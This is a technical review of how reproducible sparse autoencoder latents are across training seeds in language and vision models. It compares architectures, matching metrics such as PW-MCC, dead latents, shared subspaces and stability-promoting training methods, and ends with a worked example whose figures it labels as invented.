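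Song and colleagues' choice of sparsity settings may explain a little more of the disagreement. They compared each architecture at the setting that gave it the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, this was the sparsest setting available for five of the seven architectures, including TopK and Standard. Their scores might have kept rising at still sparser settings, possibly by different amounts. The comparison also doesn't hold sparsity equal, and a small $k$ helps TopK, whose stable share on GPT-2 rose from 50% to 62% as $k$ fell from 80 to 32. But even 62% is well short of the 81% for L1, and on Gemma, TopK still led Standard by 0.22 although the best settings for both were inside the range.

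### Dead latents, and two explanations nobody has tested

Dead latents seem the most promising explanation. They could account for the whole gap on Pythia if they made up about half of the Standard SAE's dictionary. On Gemma, the same calculation requires only about 31%:

$$\frac{0.790 - 0.572}{0.790 - 0.09} \approx 0.31$$

Song and colleagues don't say how many latents died, but neither figure is absurd for SAEs trained without countermeasures.

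The GPT-2 comparison fits this explanation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active latents miss. A latent that died even so would almost never have a match above 0.7 in another run, so it would count as unstable. Only 0.3% of the L1 SAE's latents were unstable, so hardly any can have been dead. Many L1 latents do seem to have died in the experiment where L1 did worst.

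The same explanation fits JumpReLU. It had many dead latents in Song and colleagues' Pythia experiment and scored far below TopK, but in the GPT-2 comparison it was more stable than TopK at similar levels of reconstruction. Fewer dead latents could explain its rise to 0.74 on Gemma, but Song and colleagues report only the final scores for that model.

All of this evidence is circumstantial. Counting the dead latents in each of Song and colleagues' SAEs and recomputing PW-MCC over the live ones would be a direct check, and it requires no new training. If L1 then came out ahead, the original ranking would still be correct for the whole dictionaries, since a dictionary with many dead latents is less reproducible. But the ranking would reflect how those SAEs were trained more than any effect of the L1 penalty on what live latents learn.

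The studies may also disagree because they train their L1 SAEs differently. Paulo and Belrose initialize the decoder as the transpose of the encoder, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* showed on images of digits that this choice can change the share of matched latents severalfold. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to diverge. Its alternative training method made both ReLU and TopK SAEs more stable on the layer of Gemma-2-2B that Song and colleagues used, at about the same width. If such details affect L1 and TopK SAEs by different amounts, they could change which type ranks as more stable. No study has yet varied them for both types while keeping everything else fixed.

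Why TopK should be less stable at all, as most of the evidence suggests, is also a matter of conjecture. Paulo and Belrose point out that TopK is discontinuous. A tiny change in the input can swap one active latent for another, which may give the loss more local optima for different runs to fall into. JumpReLU is a problem for this idea, because it is discontinuous too, at each latent's threshold, and it was more stable than TopK on GPT-2. (That version of JumpReLU also included a penalty similar to L1, which may have helped.)

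The EleutherAI post speculated instead that L1 SAEs are more stable because they pursue sparsity less aggressively. The TopK results seem to contradict this, since TopK SAEs become more stable as they get sparser. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* attributes TopK's lower stability to fixing the number of active latents. TopK and BatchTopK have nearly identical stability, so it seems to matter little whether the limit applies to each token or to a whole batch. HierarchicalTopK, whose latents must work at several limits, is much more stable than either.

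### The influence of the training text

All of these studies compare runs on the same text, so they provide little evidence about how a different corpus would affect stability. The link between frequency and stability gives some reason to expect a large effect. A feature for legal citations may fire often in a corpus with many court documents and almost never in one made of children's stories. It could then be stable across runs on the first corpus and missing from runs on the second, even though the language model is the same.

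Evidence on how the training text affects stability is limited. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that *FaithfulSAE* (Cho et al., 2025) found better agreement across seeds when SAEs are trained on text generated by the language model itself. Cho et al. attribute this to outside corpora containing material unlike anything the model learned to handle. If they are right, some seed dependence comes from a mismatch between the model and the text. Paulo and Belrose's main experiment should have less of this mismatch than most, because it trained SAEs on the Pile, which was also Pythia's training corpus, yet they still found only 42% of latents shared.

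Agreement between SAE runs on GPT-2 depends on something the model learned, not only on the common words both runs saw. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained the same kind of TopK SAE on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. With the trained model, a large share of latents was stable over a wide range of similarity thresholds. With the random model, the stable share collapsed and most latents were unstable. The text and the SAE's architecture are therefore not enough to produce the agreement.

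## What the unmatched features are

A latent with no counterpart in a second run could be noise from training, a real feature that the second run missed, or one of several possible descriptions of structure that both runs found. A low cosine similarity is compatible with all three, so researchers have looked at what unmatched latents fire on, what happens when they are removed, and where their decoder columns lie as a group.

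### Explanations of unmatched latents

Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct explain each latent in two of their Pythia-160M SAEs from 40 examples of its activations. The same model then used each explanation to predict which of 200 passages activate the latent. Half of the passages do, so guessing would score 0.5. The explanations scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

Latents that recur in more runs have higher explanation scores on average, and most poorly matched latents have low or middling scores. But a significant fraction of the latents found in only one run have high scores. For example, one latent that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scores 0.865. Its partner in the other run, at a cosine similarity of 0.10, responds to characters embedded in longer words. Another latent, for definite articles in legal and formal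 language, scores 0.91. Its partner, at a cosine similarity of 0.27, responds to punctuation and short connecting words and scores 0.46, which is no better than guessing.

Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs for contrast, with a high score in the first run and a low one in the second. The pairs are also weak evidence of what the second run lacks. At this size, even a random direction would typically have a nearest neighbour with a cosine of about 0.15, so the matching must have paired the citation latent with a latent left over from the other matches. The second run might still use several other latents to represent country names in citations. One could check by searching it for latents that fire on the same passages.

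A latent can have a good explanation and still be noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found high explanation scores on a randomised GPT-2, as Heap and colleagues did on randomised Pythia models, even though most of the GPT-2 latents do not recur across training runs. A high score shows that a latent fires on text someone can describe, but a network that has learned nothing can also produce such latents.

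### What stable and unstable latents contribute

The main experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* is the largest study of individual latents. It uses 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active per token. All the runs used the same activations in the same order, so they differ only in their starting weights.

A latent's reappearance probability, the chance that another run contains a similar latent, averages about 0.75, but few latents are close to that average. Many recur in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group recurs in almost none. The paper compares the stable latents (found in at least 95% of the other runs) with the unstable ones (at most 5%).

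Stable latents fire more often than unstable ones (on 0.44% of tokens against 0.18%) and are more likely to have very large activations. To measure how much each group contributes, the paper removes random sets of latents from the reconstruction, with four unstable latents for every stable one. This ratio more than compensates for the difference in firing rate, since four unstable latents have a combined rate of $4 \times 0.18\% = 0.72\%$.

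Removing the unstable latents lowered explained variance only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable latents lowered it much more. When the incomplete reconstructions replaced GPT-2's activations, removing stable latents again worsened next-token prediction much more than removing unstable ones.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* found something similar in vision models, using effects on the output instead of decoder similarity. It selected latents whose removal had nearly the same effect as removing their match in each of the four other runs. In nine of the ten SAEs from two settings, these latents reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. In the third setting, this was true of only one of the five SAEs.

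The masking test suggests that unstable latents matter less per firing as well as in total, because the unstable sets fired more often and still did less damage. But this is an average, and it provides almost no information about rare latents. If a latent fires on a fraction $\omega$ of tokens and removing it raises the loss by $\delta$ on each of them, the mean loss rises by $\omega\delta$:

| Latent | Firing rate $\omega$ | Cost per firing $\delta$ | Rise in mean loss |
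|---|---|---|---|
| rare but important | 0.000001 | 2 | 0.000002 |
| common but minor | 0.0044 | 0.001 | 0.0000044 |

A rise of 2 in the loss (in natural-log units) makes the correct token about seven times less likely, yet the common latent has more than twice the effect on the mean loss. Removing latents in large random sets makes such cases even harder to detect. Finding them would require removing latents one at a time and measuring the loss only on the tokens where each one fires.

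In the abstract of its ICML version, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes stability as a "practical faithfulness filter" for SAE-based interpretability. Researchers who discard every unstable latent would lose little reconstruction quality, but they could lose the rare feature that a safety audit was meant to find.

The masking result also doesn't mean that an SAE trained without unstable directions would do equally well. When SAEs in the paper were started from frequently recurring latents and trained briefly, some latents drifted to less reproducible directions. According to the paper, this suggests that such directions can help reconstruction.

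### Word fragments and phrases

The explanations of stable and unstable latents differ in kind as well as in quality. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to write and test them. Typical unstable latents fire on words that start with "Tor" or "wr". Typical stable latents fire on reflexive pronouns, on "no longer" and related negations, or on "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The table shows how often certain words occur in the explanations, grouped by how often the latent reappears in other runs:

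| Word in the explanation | Below 5% | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Number of latents | 1,020 | 220 | 1,053 | 6,547 |

The sharpest change is between the first two columns. Latents that recur in 5–10% of runs look much more like stable ones, so the focus on spelling is mostly limited to latents that almost never recur. The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, given 100 labelled explanations as examples and no other data, sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

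The table includes only latents whose explanations scored above 0.7, which is a lenient cut-off. According to the paper, each explanation was tested on 14 passages, 12 of which apparently made the latent fire, so an evaluator that always answered yes would score 0.86. The share of perfect scores is more informative, and it was about 4.5 times as high for stable latents as for unstable ones.

A latent about spelling isn't necessarily noise, because GPT-2 reads many words in pieces and has to keep track of how a word began in order to complete it. But some of the unstable latents do look arbitrary. The explanation of one lists "Perr", "Phys", "iodin" and "Coleman", which have little in common. Perhaps the SAE has too few latents to give each rare token its own, and each run arbitrarily groups the same leftover tokens in a different way.

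### Subspaces shared by unstable latents

If runs group the same material differently, their unstable latents should occupy the same part of activation space even though individual columns don't match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests for this in three ways.

The first measure is effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a group of columns really uses. Put the columns of the group into a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how strongly the columns extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

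$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Singular values of 3 and 1 give 1.75, because the second direction counts for less.

In groups of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with 81% for stable latents. For latents that recur in at most 1% of other runs, it was 59%. Unstable latents are therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions than stable ones, but they still use roughly 450 to 500, most of the space.

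The second test checks whether the unstable latents of different runs use the same dimensions:

1. Collect the unstable columns of run $a$ in a matrix $X_a$ and find the $r$ perpendicular directions that capture the most of their squared length.
2. Project the unstable columns of another run, $X_s$, onto those $r$ directions. Write $P_a$ for this projection.
3. Compute the share of squared length that survives, $\|P_a X_s\|_F^2 / \|X_s\|_F^2$.
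4. Compare it with the share that the best $r$ directions of run $s$ itself would capture.

The shares in steps 3 and 4, averaged over all pairs of the 96 runs, were close for both stable and unstable latents. So the main directions of one run's unstable latents also describe another run's unstable latents well.

Close agreement means more at small $r$, because a random direction has, on average, a share $r/768$ of its squared length in any fixed subspace of $r$ dimensions. At $r = 450$, that share is 59%. All decoder columns also tend to lean towards the directions in which activations vary most, which would produce some transfer even if unstable latents had nothing special in common. A good control would be to try to capture the unstable latents of run $s$ with the main directions of run $a$'s stable latents. If those did just as well, the test would show only that decoders resemble each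 other in general.

The third test helps with this problem because it compares unstable latents with all the others. It uses a logistic regression, trained on one run, to predict from a decoder column alone whether the latent is unstable. The classifier performed nearly the same on that run and another, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.73 for latents that never recur. Labelling every latent unstable would score below 0.2, since only about a tenth are unstable.

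The logistic regression's success means that unstable columns tend to lie on the same side of a flat boundary in every run. This is good evidence that instability has a reproducible location in activation space, but not that two runs span the same small subspace there. The two claims differ because a flat boundary couldn't separate out a subspace whose columns point equally often in opposite directions.

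### A synthetic case of unrecoverable features

Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2, so *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also uses synthetic data in which ambiguity within a subspace should occur. In the main version of this data, 80 true features can point in any direction in a 32-dimensional space, and another 20 all lie in one plane. Each sample is the sum of eight features, each with a coefficient of 1.

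Uniqueness theorems do not cover the 20 features in the plane. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails as soon as two features can be active together. Consistent with this, the TopK SAEs' latents for the 80 unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true features almost perfectly, while latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25 and matched less well. However, the subspaces that these less stable latents spanned were clearly more similar across runs than random subspaces.

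The experiment shows that reproducible subspaces can coexist with unstable latents, but rotation within the plane probably isn't the only cause of the instability. A cosine threshold of 0.7 accepts directions within about 45° on either side of a latent, or a quarter of the circle. Since activations can't be negative, an SAE needs at least three latents to cover a plane. With three latents at random angles, any direction in the plane would have a match about 58% of the time, and with 20, more than 99% of the time. The observed match rate of 25% suggests that many of the learned latents point partly out of the plane, mixing it with other features.

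The data also still contain information about the individual features. The paper took samples with exactly one active unstable latent, subtracted the other latents' contribution to the SAE's reconstruction, and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were considerably closer to the true features than the SAE's own columns were. This works only as a diagnostic, because it requires knowing how many features to look for. Fixing the improved columns in place and retraining the encoder didn't improve reconstruction. In this example, the ambiguity therefore comes at least partly from how the SAE describes the data rather than from the data themselves.

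For language models, the paper presents the shared subspace as one mechanism that can produce instability, but the evidence doesn't show that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that instability is expected if concepts are not single directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for days of the week, temperatures and colours lie along curved shapes with a few dimensions. Moving an activation along one of these shapes, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, changes the model's output smoothly.

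An SAE can represent a shape like this in two main ways. A small, fixed group of latents can span the subspace that contains the shape, or many latents can tile the shape, each firing on one stretch of it. Neither way determines a unique set of latents, because many sets of axes span the same subspace and tiling latents can divide a circle at different points. Two runs could therefore learn different latents that describe the shape equally well.

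Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 and found a mixture of the two. The SAEs used many more latents to describe a shape than the shape has dimensions, and individual latents covered overlapping parts of it. Among the latents that represented years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others indicated the decade.

This supports the argument's premise but not yet its conclusion, because the main experiments don't compare SAEs trained with different seeds. It is also unclear how much of the instability in GPT-2 the argument could explain, because most of the unstable latents have explanations about spelling rather than colours or dates, although spelling may well be multidimensional too.

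Comparing subspaces requires first deciding which latents belong together, which is difficult in practice. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for each of three concepts and tried to recover the groups. Decoder cosine failed, since latents that jointly describe a shape may be nearly perpendicular. Two measures based on firing worked best: how often one latent fires given that another does, and an Ising model, which estimates how strongly two latents promote or suppress each other's firing after accounting for the rest. The test covered only nine latents, but it suggests grouping latents by activation before comparing the groups' geometry.

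Once there is a group in each run, principal angles give a suitable score. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be matrices whose $r$ perpendicular columns of length 1 span the two groups. The subspace similarity is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\|Q_A^\top Q_B\|_F^2,$$

the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces. It is 1 if they coincide, however the axes within them are rotated. For random subspaces in $m$ dimensions it averages $r/m$. In GPT-2 that is about 0.003 for a pair of latents and 0.65 for a subspace of 500 dimensions, so the score is much more informative for small groups. A cosine match can't detect this kind of agreement because it compares one column with one other column at a time.

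### Shared structure and shared function

Even if two runs share a subspace, their latents may not do the same things in the network. *PhysSAE* claims that function is more stable than geometry. In its physics-informed networks, matched latents from different SAE seeds have a mean cosine of 0.353, and only 1.5% of pairs are above 0.7. (Random directions would reach about 0.26 with 512 latents in 128 dimensions.) The property it calls stable is causal localisation, which it measures by removing a latent from the network's hidden state and finding the smallest part of space and time that contains 80% of the resulting change in the output. That part averaged 32% of the domain for SAE latents and 59% for principal components, a standard non-sparse alternative.

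The two halves of the claim involve different seeds. The low cosine similarity is between SAEs trained on the same network, while the localisation result comes from comparing the three networks trained for each equation. The published procedure removes latents from only the first SAE on each network, so it can't show that a second SAE on the same network would give the same localisation. The paper says that localisation varied by less than 0.05 across network seeds for four of the six equations, but the table it cites gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which may include differences between physical quantities.

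Localisation is also a weak measure of function in these networks because their output is linear in the hidden state. Removing latent $k$, with activation $z_k$ and decoder column $d_k$, changes the output at position $x$ and time $t$ by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\; W_{out}\, d_k.$$

The second factor is the same everywhere, so the map of the effect has the same shape as the map of the latent's activation. Localisation measures only how concentrated a latent's firing is, and the L1 penalty encourages concentrated firing in every run. Two SAEs could have equally localised latents that respond to entirely different things. The paper's control latents, which had similar average activations but were not selected for tracking a physical quantity, also suggest that localisation does not indicate what a latent responds to. By the paper's formula, they were more localised than the selected latents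 for four of the six equations, although this contradicts the text's interpretation of the sign.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* reports a more demanding test. Weighted sums of latents from the other dictionary reproduced the effect of removing a latent for under 1% of the 3,814 weak matches. The other dictionary has several times as many columns as dimensions, so its span almost certainly contains the missing direction, but the weighted sums lack the right firing pattern.

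Two runs may describe the same structure even when their latents don't match. Suppose one run has latents for $u$ and $v$, and the other has latents for $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt2$. On an input of $v$ alone, the first run's $u$ latent is inactive, but the second run's $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ latent fires. No fixed weighting of the second pair can reproduce the $u$ latent on every input, even though both pairs span the same plane. A researcher who removes or steers with one latent therefore can't expect to find the same edit in another run, even where the subspace recurs. A fairer test of shared function would remove a whole group of latents in each run and compare the effects.

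## Using matching scores to compare training methods

Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction on average, so a training method that produces fewer of them may be preferable. Matching scores also change with width, sparsity and the number of live latents, so a higher score is evidence for a method only if these are the same for all the methods compared.

### What to hold equal

The SAEs trained with the two methods should have the same width. If one method leaves many latents dead, the comparison also needs an ordinary SAE whose width equals the number of live latents.

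Sparsity and reconstruction are harder to equalise, because two methods rarely match on both. In the GPT-2 experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for example, a JumpReLU SAE had a stable share 6 points higher than a TopK SAE with about equal reconstruction, but 10 points higher than one with roughly equal sparsity. The general solution is to train SAEs with each method at several sparsity levels and plot stability against explained variance. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how accurate the reconstruction needs to be.

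Tuning effort affects the comparison because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose all of a method's settings are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of six settings will then score about 0.013 above average, and the best of 24 about 0.019 above. That difference is negligible if two methods are 0.1 apart, but it matters if they are 0.02 apart. Each method should get the same number of trials, and its best settings should be rerun with new seeds.

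### Choosing k

Reconstruction quality can't be used to choose $k$ for a TopK SAE, because it keeps improving as $k$ grows. Song and colleagues propose trying a range of values and choosing the one with the highest PW-MCC. They argue that PW-MCC should peak at an intermediate $k$, because too large a $k$ leaves room for near-duplicate latents, and which of these are used differs between runs, while too small a $k$ makes runs represent concepts inconsistently.

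Their synthetic test has 40 true features in eight dimensions, with eight active in each sample. They trained SAEs with 40 latents five times at each even $k$ from 2 to 16. GT-MCC was highest at $k = 8$, the true number of active features. It fell steeply at lower $k$ and slowly at higher $k$, so they advise erring on the high side, at 1.2 to 1.5 times the true value.

The test supports the idea less than it seems to, because it plots GT-MCC rather than PW-MCC. It shows that a best $k$ exists, but not that someone could find it without knowing the true features. Song and colleagues also list high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction as a possible sign that $k$ is too small. If that happens, choosing the $k$ with the highest PW-MCC would give the wrong value.

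The setting is also odd for this purpose because it has only eight dimensions, while the spark condition needs at least $2k = 16$. Any eight linearly independent directions can express every vector in eight dimensions, so at $k = 8$ almost any dictionary could reconstruct the data perfectly with an ideal encoder. If training still favours the true features, it is probably because the SAE's encoder is limited. The score expected by chance is also high, since the nearest of 40 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.76 (from the same formula as before). Repeating the experiment in 32 dimensions and plotting both scores would be a better test and would take little compute.

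The results on language models are mixed. On Pythia-160M the best $k$ was 20, the lowest of the six values tried, so an even lower value might score higher. On Gemma-2-2B the best was 80, and two smaller values scored lower, which looks like a real peak, although only two seeds were used. On GPT-2, stability had no peak in the range tested, so someone who chose $k$ by stability alone would keep lowering it and make reconstruction worse.

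It therefore seems safer to set a minimum reconstruction quality first and then use PW-MCC to choose among the values of $k$ that meet it. If the best value is at the edge of the range tested, the range should be extended. If the scores of several values differ by less than the spread between seeds, the value with the best reconstruction is the natural choice.

### Methods that build agreement into training

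The most direct way to make SAEs agree is to reward them for it. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced mutual feature regularisation, which trains $N$ SAEs in parallel and adds a penalty to their loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1-\mathrm{MMCS}\big(W^{(i)},W^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

MMCS is the mean maximum cosine similarity, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight. The method also restarts an SAE if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

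The motivation came from synthetic data with 512 true features in 256 dimensions. Latents that were similar across two ordinary runs tended to resemble a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. However, each SAE had a cluster of rarely firing latents that agreed closely across runs but matched no true feature. The cluster contained about 15 latents in some runs and about five in others. Restarting the worse runs raised the correlation to 0.668. Adding the penalty as well eliminated the cluster, and the SAEs recovered more of the true features.

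That recovery is good evidence, because the penalty has no access to the true features. The loss directly rewards agreement between SAEs trained together, so their agreement is not evidence of stability. A fair stability test would train two groups separately and compute PW-MCC between SAEs from different groups. Marks and colleagues also report up to 21% lower reconstruction loss on GPT-2 small, but those SAEs were trained on only two million tokens, so the penalty may just have sped up early learning.

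Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, introduced the archetypal constraint, which makes each decoder vector a weighted average of real activation vectors:

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

Here the rows of $A$ are activation vectors and the rows of $D$ are decoder vectors. A relaxed version allows small departures from the average. Fel and colleagues measure stability as the mean cosine similarity under the best one-to-one matching, which is essentially PW-MCC. Over four runs on the vision model DINOv2, ordinary TopK SAEs scored about 0.5. They report that archetypal SAEs are more stable than ordinary SAEs, about as stable as older dictionary-learning methods, and reconstruct no worse than ordinary SAEs. These results may not carry over to language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* leaves archetypal SAEs out of its comparison because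 they did not reach competitive reconstruction on text activations.

The constraint also changes the chance level. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common mean vector of length 1 and an independent random vector of length 1. The average of $q$ such activations keeps the whole mean, but the squared length of its random part shrinks to $1/q$. In high dimensions, two averages of unrelated activations then have a cosine of about

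$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/q} = \frac{q}{q+1},$$

which is 0.5 for single activations and 0.8 for averages of four. Two archetypal dictionaries could therefore score 0.8 without having learned anything. Subtracting the mean first would remove this particular effect. In general, the right baseline is to draw random weighted averages of the data and match those.

The other control is to train an ordinary SAE with the same setup as the constrained one, but without the constraint. *Ablating Archetypes* ran this control and found that the shared k-means initialization was enough to explain the gain in stability.

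### Methods that keep fewer or better-tested latents

The weight penalty in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the following term to the loss:

$$\lambda_w\big(\|W_{enc}\|_F^2 + \|W_{dec}\|_F^2\big)$$

In the language-model experiments, the decoder columns have a fixed length, so the second part is constant and the penalty only shrinks the encoder. Most latents collapse to zero, and the rest match far better across seeds.

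The baseline in this comparison looks weak. Fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 without the penalty, compared with about 50% of live latents with it. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that 49% of latents recur in TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M without any weight penalty. The models and matching rules differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but part of the gain may come from an unusually unstable baseline.

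The paper also includes a downstream test, which sampled 300 live latents from each SAE, had a language model explain them, and used each explained latent to steer text generation on three prompts. GPT-5.1 judged whether steering had changed how the text related to the explanation. The success rate rose from 6.3% (57 of 900 attempts) to 13.0% (72 of 555).

The second figure has a smaller denominator because 115 of the 300 regularised latents had no valid explanation, so they weren't used for steering. Counting them as failures gives 72 of 900, or 8.0%. The regularised SAE also has only 1,699 live latents. If the sampled rates hold for the whole dictionary, about 140 latents would steer successfully with the penalty and 1,040 without it. So the penalty makes a randomly chosen explained latent more likely to work, but leaves far fewer working latents overall. Steering with random directions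 would show how much of either rate is noise in the judging.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* selects stable latents explicitly. It trains several SAEs and pools their decoder columns, skipping any column whose cosine similarity to one already in the pool is 0.7 or more. It then estimates how often each remaining latent reappears across the runs, initializes a new SAE with the 16,384 most frequent ones, and trains it briefly on about two million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE initialized with the least frequent latents did worse than one trained from random weights for the same two million tokens.

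The paper also compared the new SAE with an ordinary TopK SAE on SAEBench, a standard set of tests:

| Test | Ordinary TopK | Pooled stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The first two tests measure how well latents identify and describe concepts, and the last two measure whether removing latents has the intended effect. Pooling slightly improves results on the first two tests and slightly worsens them on the last two. On this evidence, pooled latents are about as useful as ordinary ones.

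Because the method selects latents for high reappearance, their high reappearance is partly guaranteed and, with few runs, partly luck. If the pool comes from four SAEs, a latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.5 will be found in all three other runs one time in eight. Estimating the probabilities again on runs outside the pool would correct for this. A stricter test would be to build two dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compute PW-MCC between them, since another laboratory repeating the procedure would also use separate runs. The method's main drawback is that training a pool of ten SAEs takes about ten times as much compute as training one.

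### Methods that change the training rule

Group Bias Adaptation, the method of Chen and colleagues, controls how often each latent fires. It divides the latents into ten groups with target firing rates from 10% down to 0.1%. Ordinary gradient training updates the weights but not the biases. Every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts the bias $b_m$ of each latent according to its recent firing rate $\hat p_m$ and its group's target $p_k$:

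$$b_m \leftarrow \begin{cases}\max(b_m - \gamma_-\, r_m,\; -1) & \text{if } \hat p_m > p_k\\ \min(b_m + \gamma_+\, \bar r_k,\; 0) & \text{if } \hat p_m < 10^{-6}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_m$ is the latent's largest recent pre-activation value, $\bar r_k$ is the average of $r_m$ over the group's live latents, and $\gamma_-$ and $\gamma_+$ are small step sizes. The first line makes latents that fire too often fire less, and the second revives those that have nearly stopped firing.

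On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, the method reconstructed about as well as TopK and better than L1 at equal sparsity. It was more consistent than TopK but usually less consistent than L1, so it offers a compromise between the two. One reason to think the gain in consistency over TopK is real is that the rule constrains firing rates, not directions. Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version with one group recovers the true features when the data follow their statistical model. The comparison was also fair on tuning, because the method used one default setting. However, the published consistency score covers at most about 200 latents per dictionary, rather than all live latents.

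Another option is to change how the loss weighs reconstruction errors. Let $e = x - \hat x$ be the error and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained TopK SAEs with the loss

$$e^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,e, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the usual squared error. Larger values give more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce the unstable share, but it also lowered explained variance substantially. Explained variance is a somewhat unfair test here, because the SAE was trained to minimise a weighted error. The effect on the language model's next-token predictions would be a more neutral measure.

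The same paper mentions ordered SAEs, from *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which train longer and longer prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the input. This reportedly makes features more consistent by reducing the freedom to reorder them. PW-MCC ignores order, so fixing the order can't by itself raise the score. Training on prefixes could raise it only by changing which directions the SAE learns. Matryoshka SAEs, which use a few large prefixes, scored lower than BatchTopK SAEs on both language models that Song and colleagues tested, so nesting doesn't guarantee a higher score.

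Training on text generated by the language model, as in *FaithfulSAE*, needs a different control. Generated text may be less varied than human writing, which could make it easier for separate runs to learn the same features. SAEs from both training methods should therefore be tested on the same human-written text, to check whether the more stable ones lack features that rarely activate on generated text.

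### A worked decision

The following numbers are invented. Two SAEs are trained with different methods, and each is retrained with three new seeds. Both have 10,000 latents, of which 50 are active on each token.

| Invented results | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| PW-MCC | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Shared fraction (decoder cosine of at least 0.7) | 64% | 58% |
| Variance explained | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Dead latents | 2% | 35% |

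A looks better on every row. But if dead latents match at a chance level of 0.15, the means over live latents are

$$\frac{0.74 - 0.02(0.15)}{0.98} \approx 0.75 \;\text{ for A}, \qquad \frac{0.62 - 0.35(0.15)}{0.65} \approx 0.87 \;\text{ for B}.$$

The shared fraction among live latents is 65% for A and 89% for B. Someone promoting B's method could cite these figures as evidence of a large improvement in stability.

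To test that claim, one would train A's method at a width of 6,500, the number of live latents in B. Suppose this gives a PW-MCC of 0.81 and explains 0.85 of the variance. Suppose also that reducing the active latents from 50 to 40 then raises PW-MCC to 0.84 and lowers explained variance to 0.83, the same as B's. The gap in PW-MCC would shrink from 0.12 to 0.03, so most of B's advantage would have come from having fewer latents and explaining less variance. If scores vary by about 0.01 between pairs of seeds, the remaining 0.03 is probably a real difference between the methods.

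Of the original two SAEs, A is the better choice for a dictionary that other researchers will build on, published with a label on each latent showing whether it recurred. It reconstructs better than B and has more shared latents (6,400 versus 5,800). Anyone who has a second run of A can mark the latents that recur and treat the other 3,600 with caution. Up to 200 of those 3,600 are dead, but full reconstruction still requires the live ones. B would be preferable only for someone who had to pick latents from a single run without knowing which ones recur.
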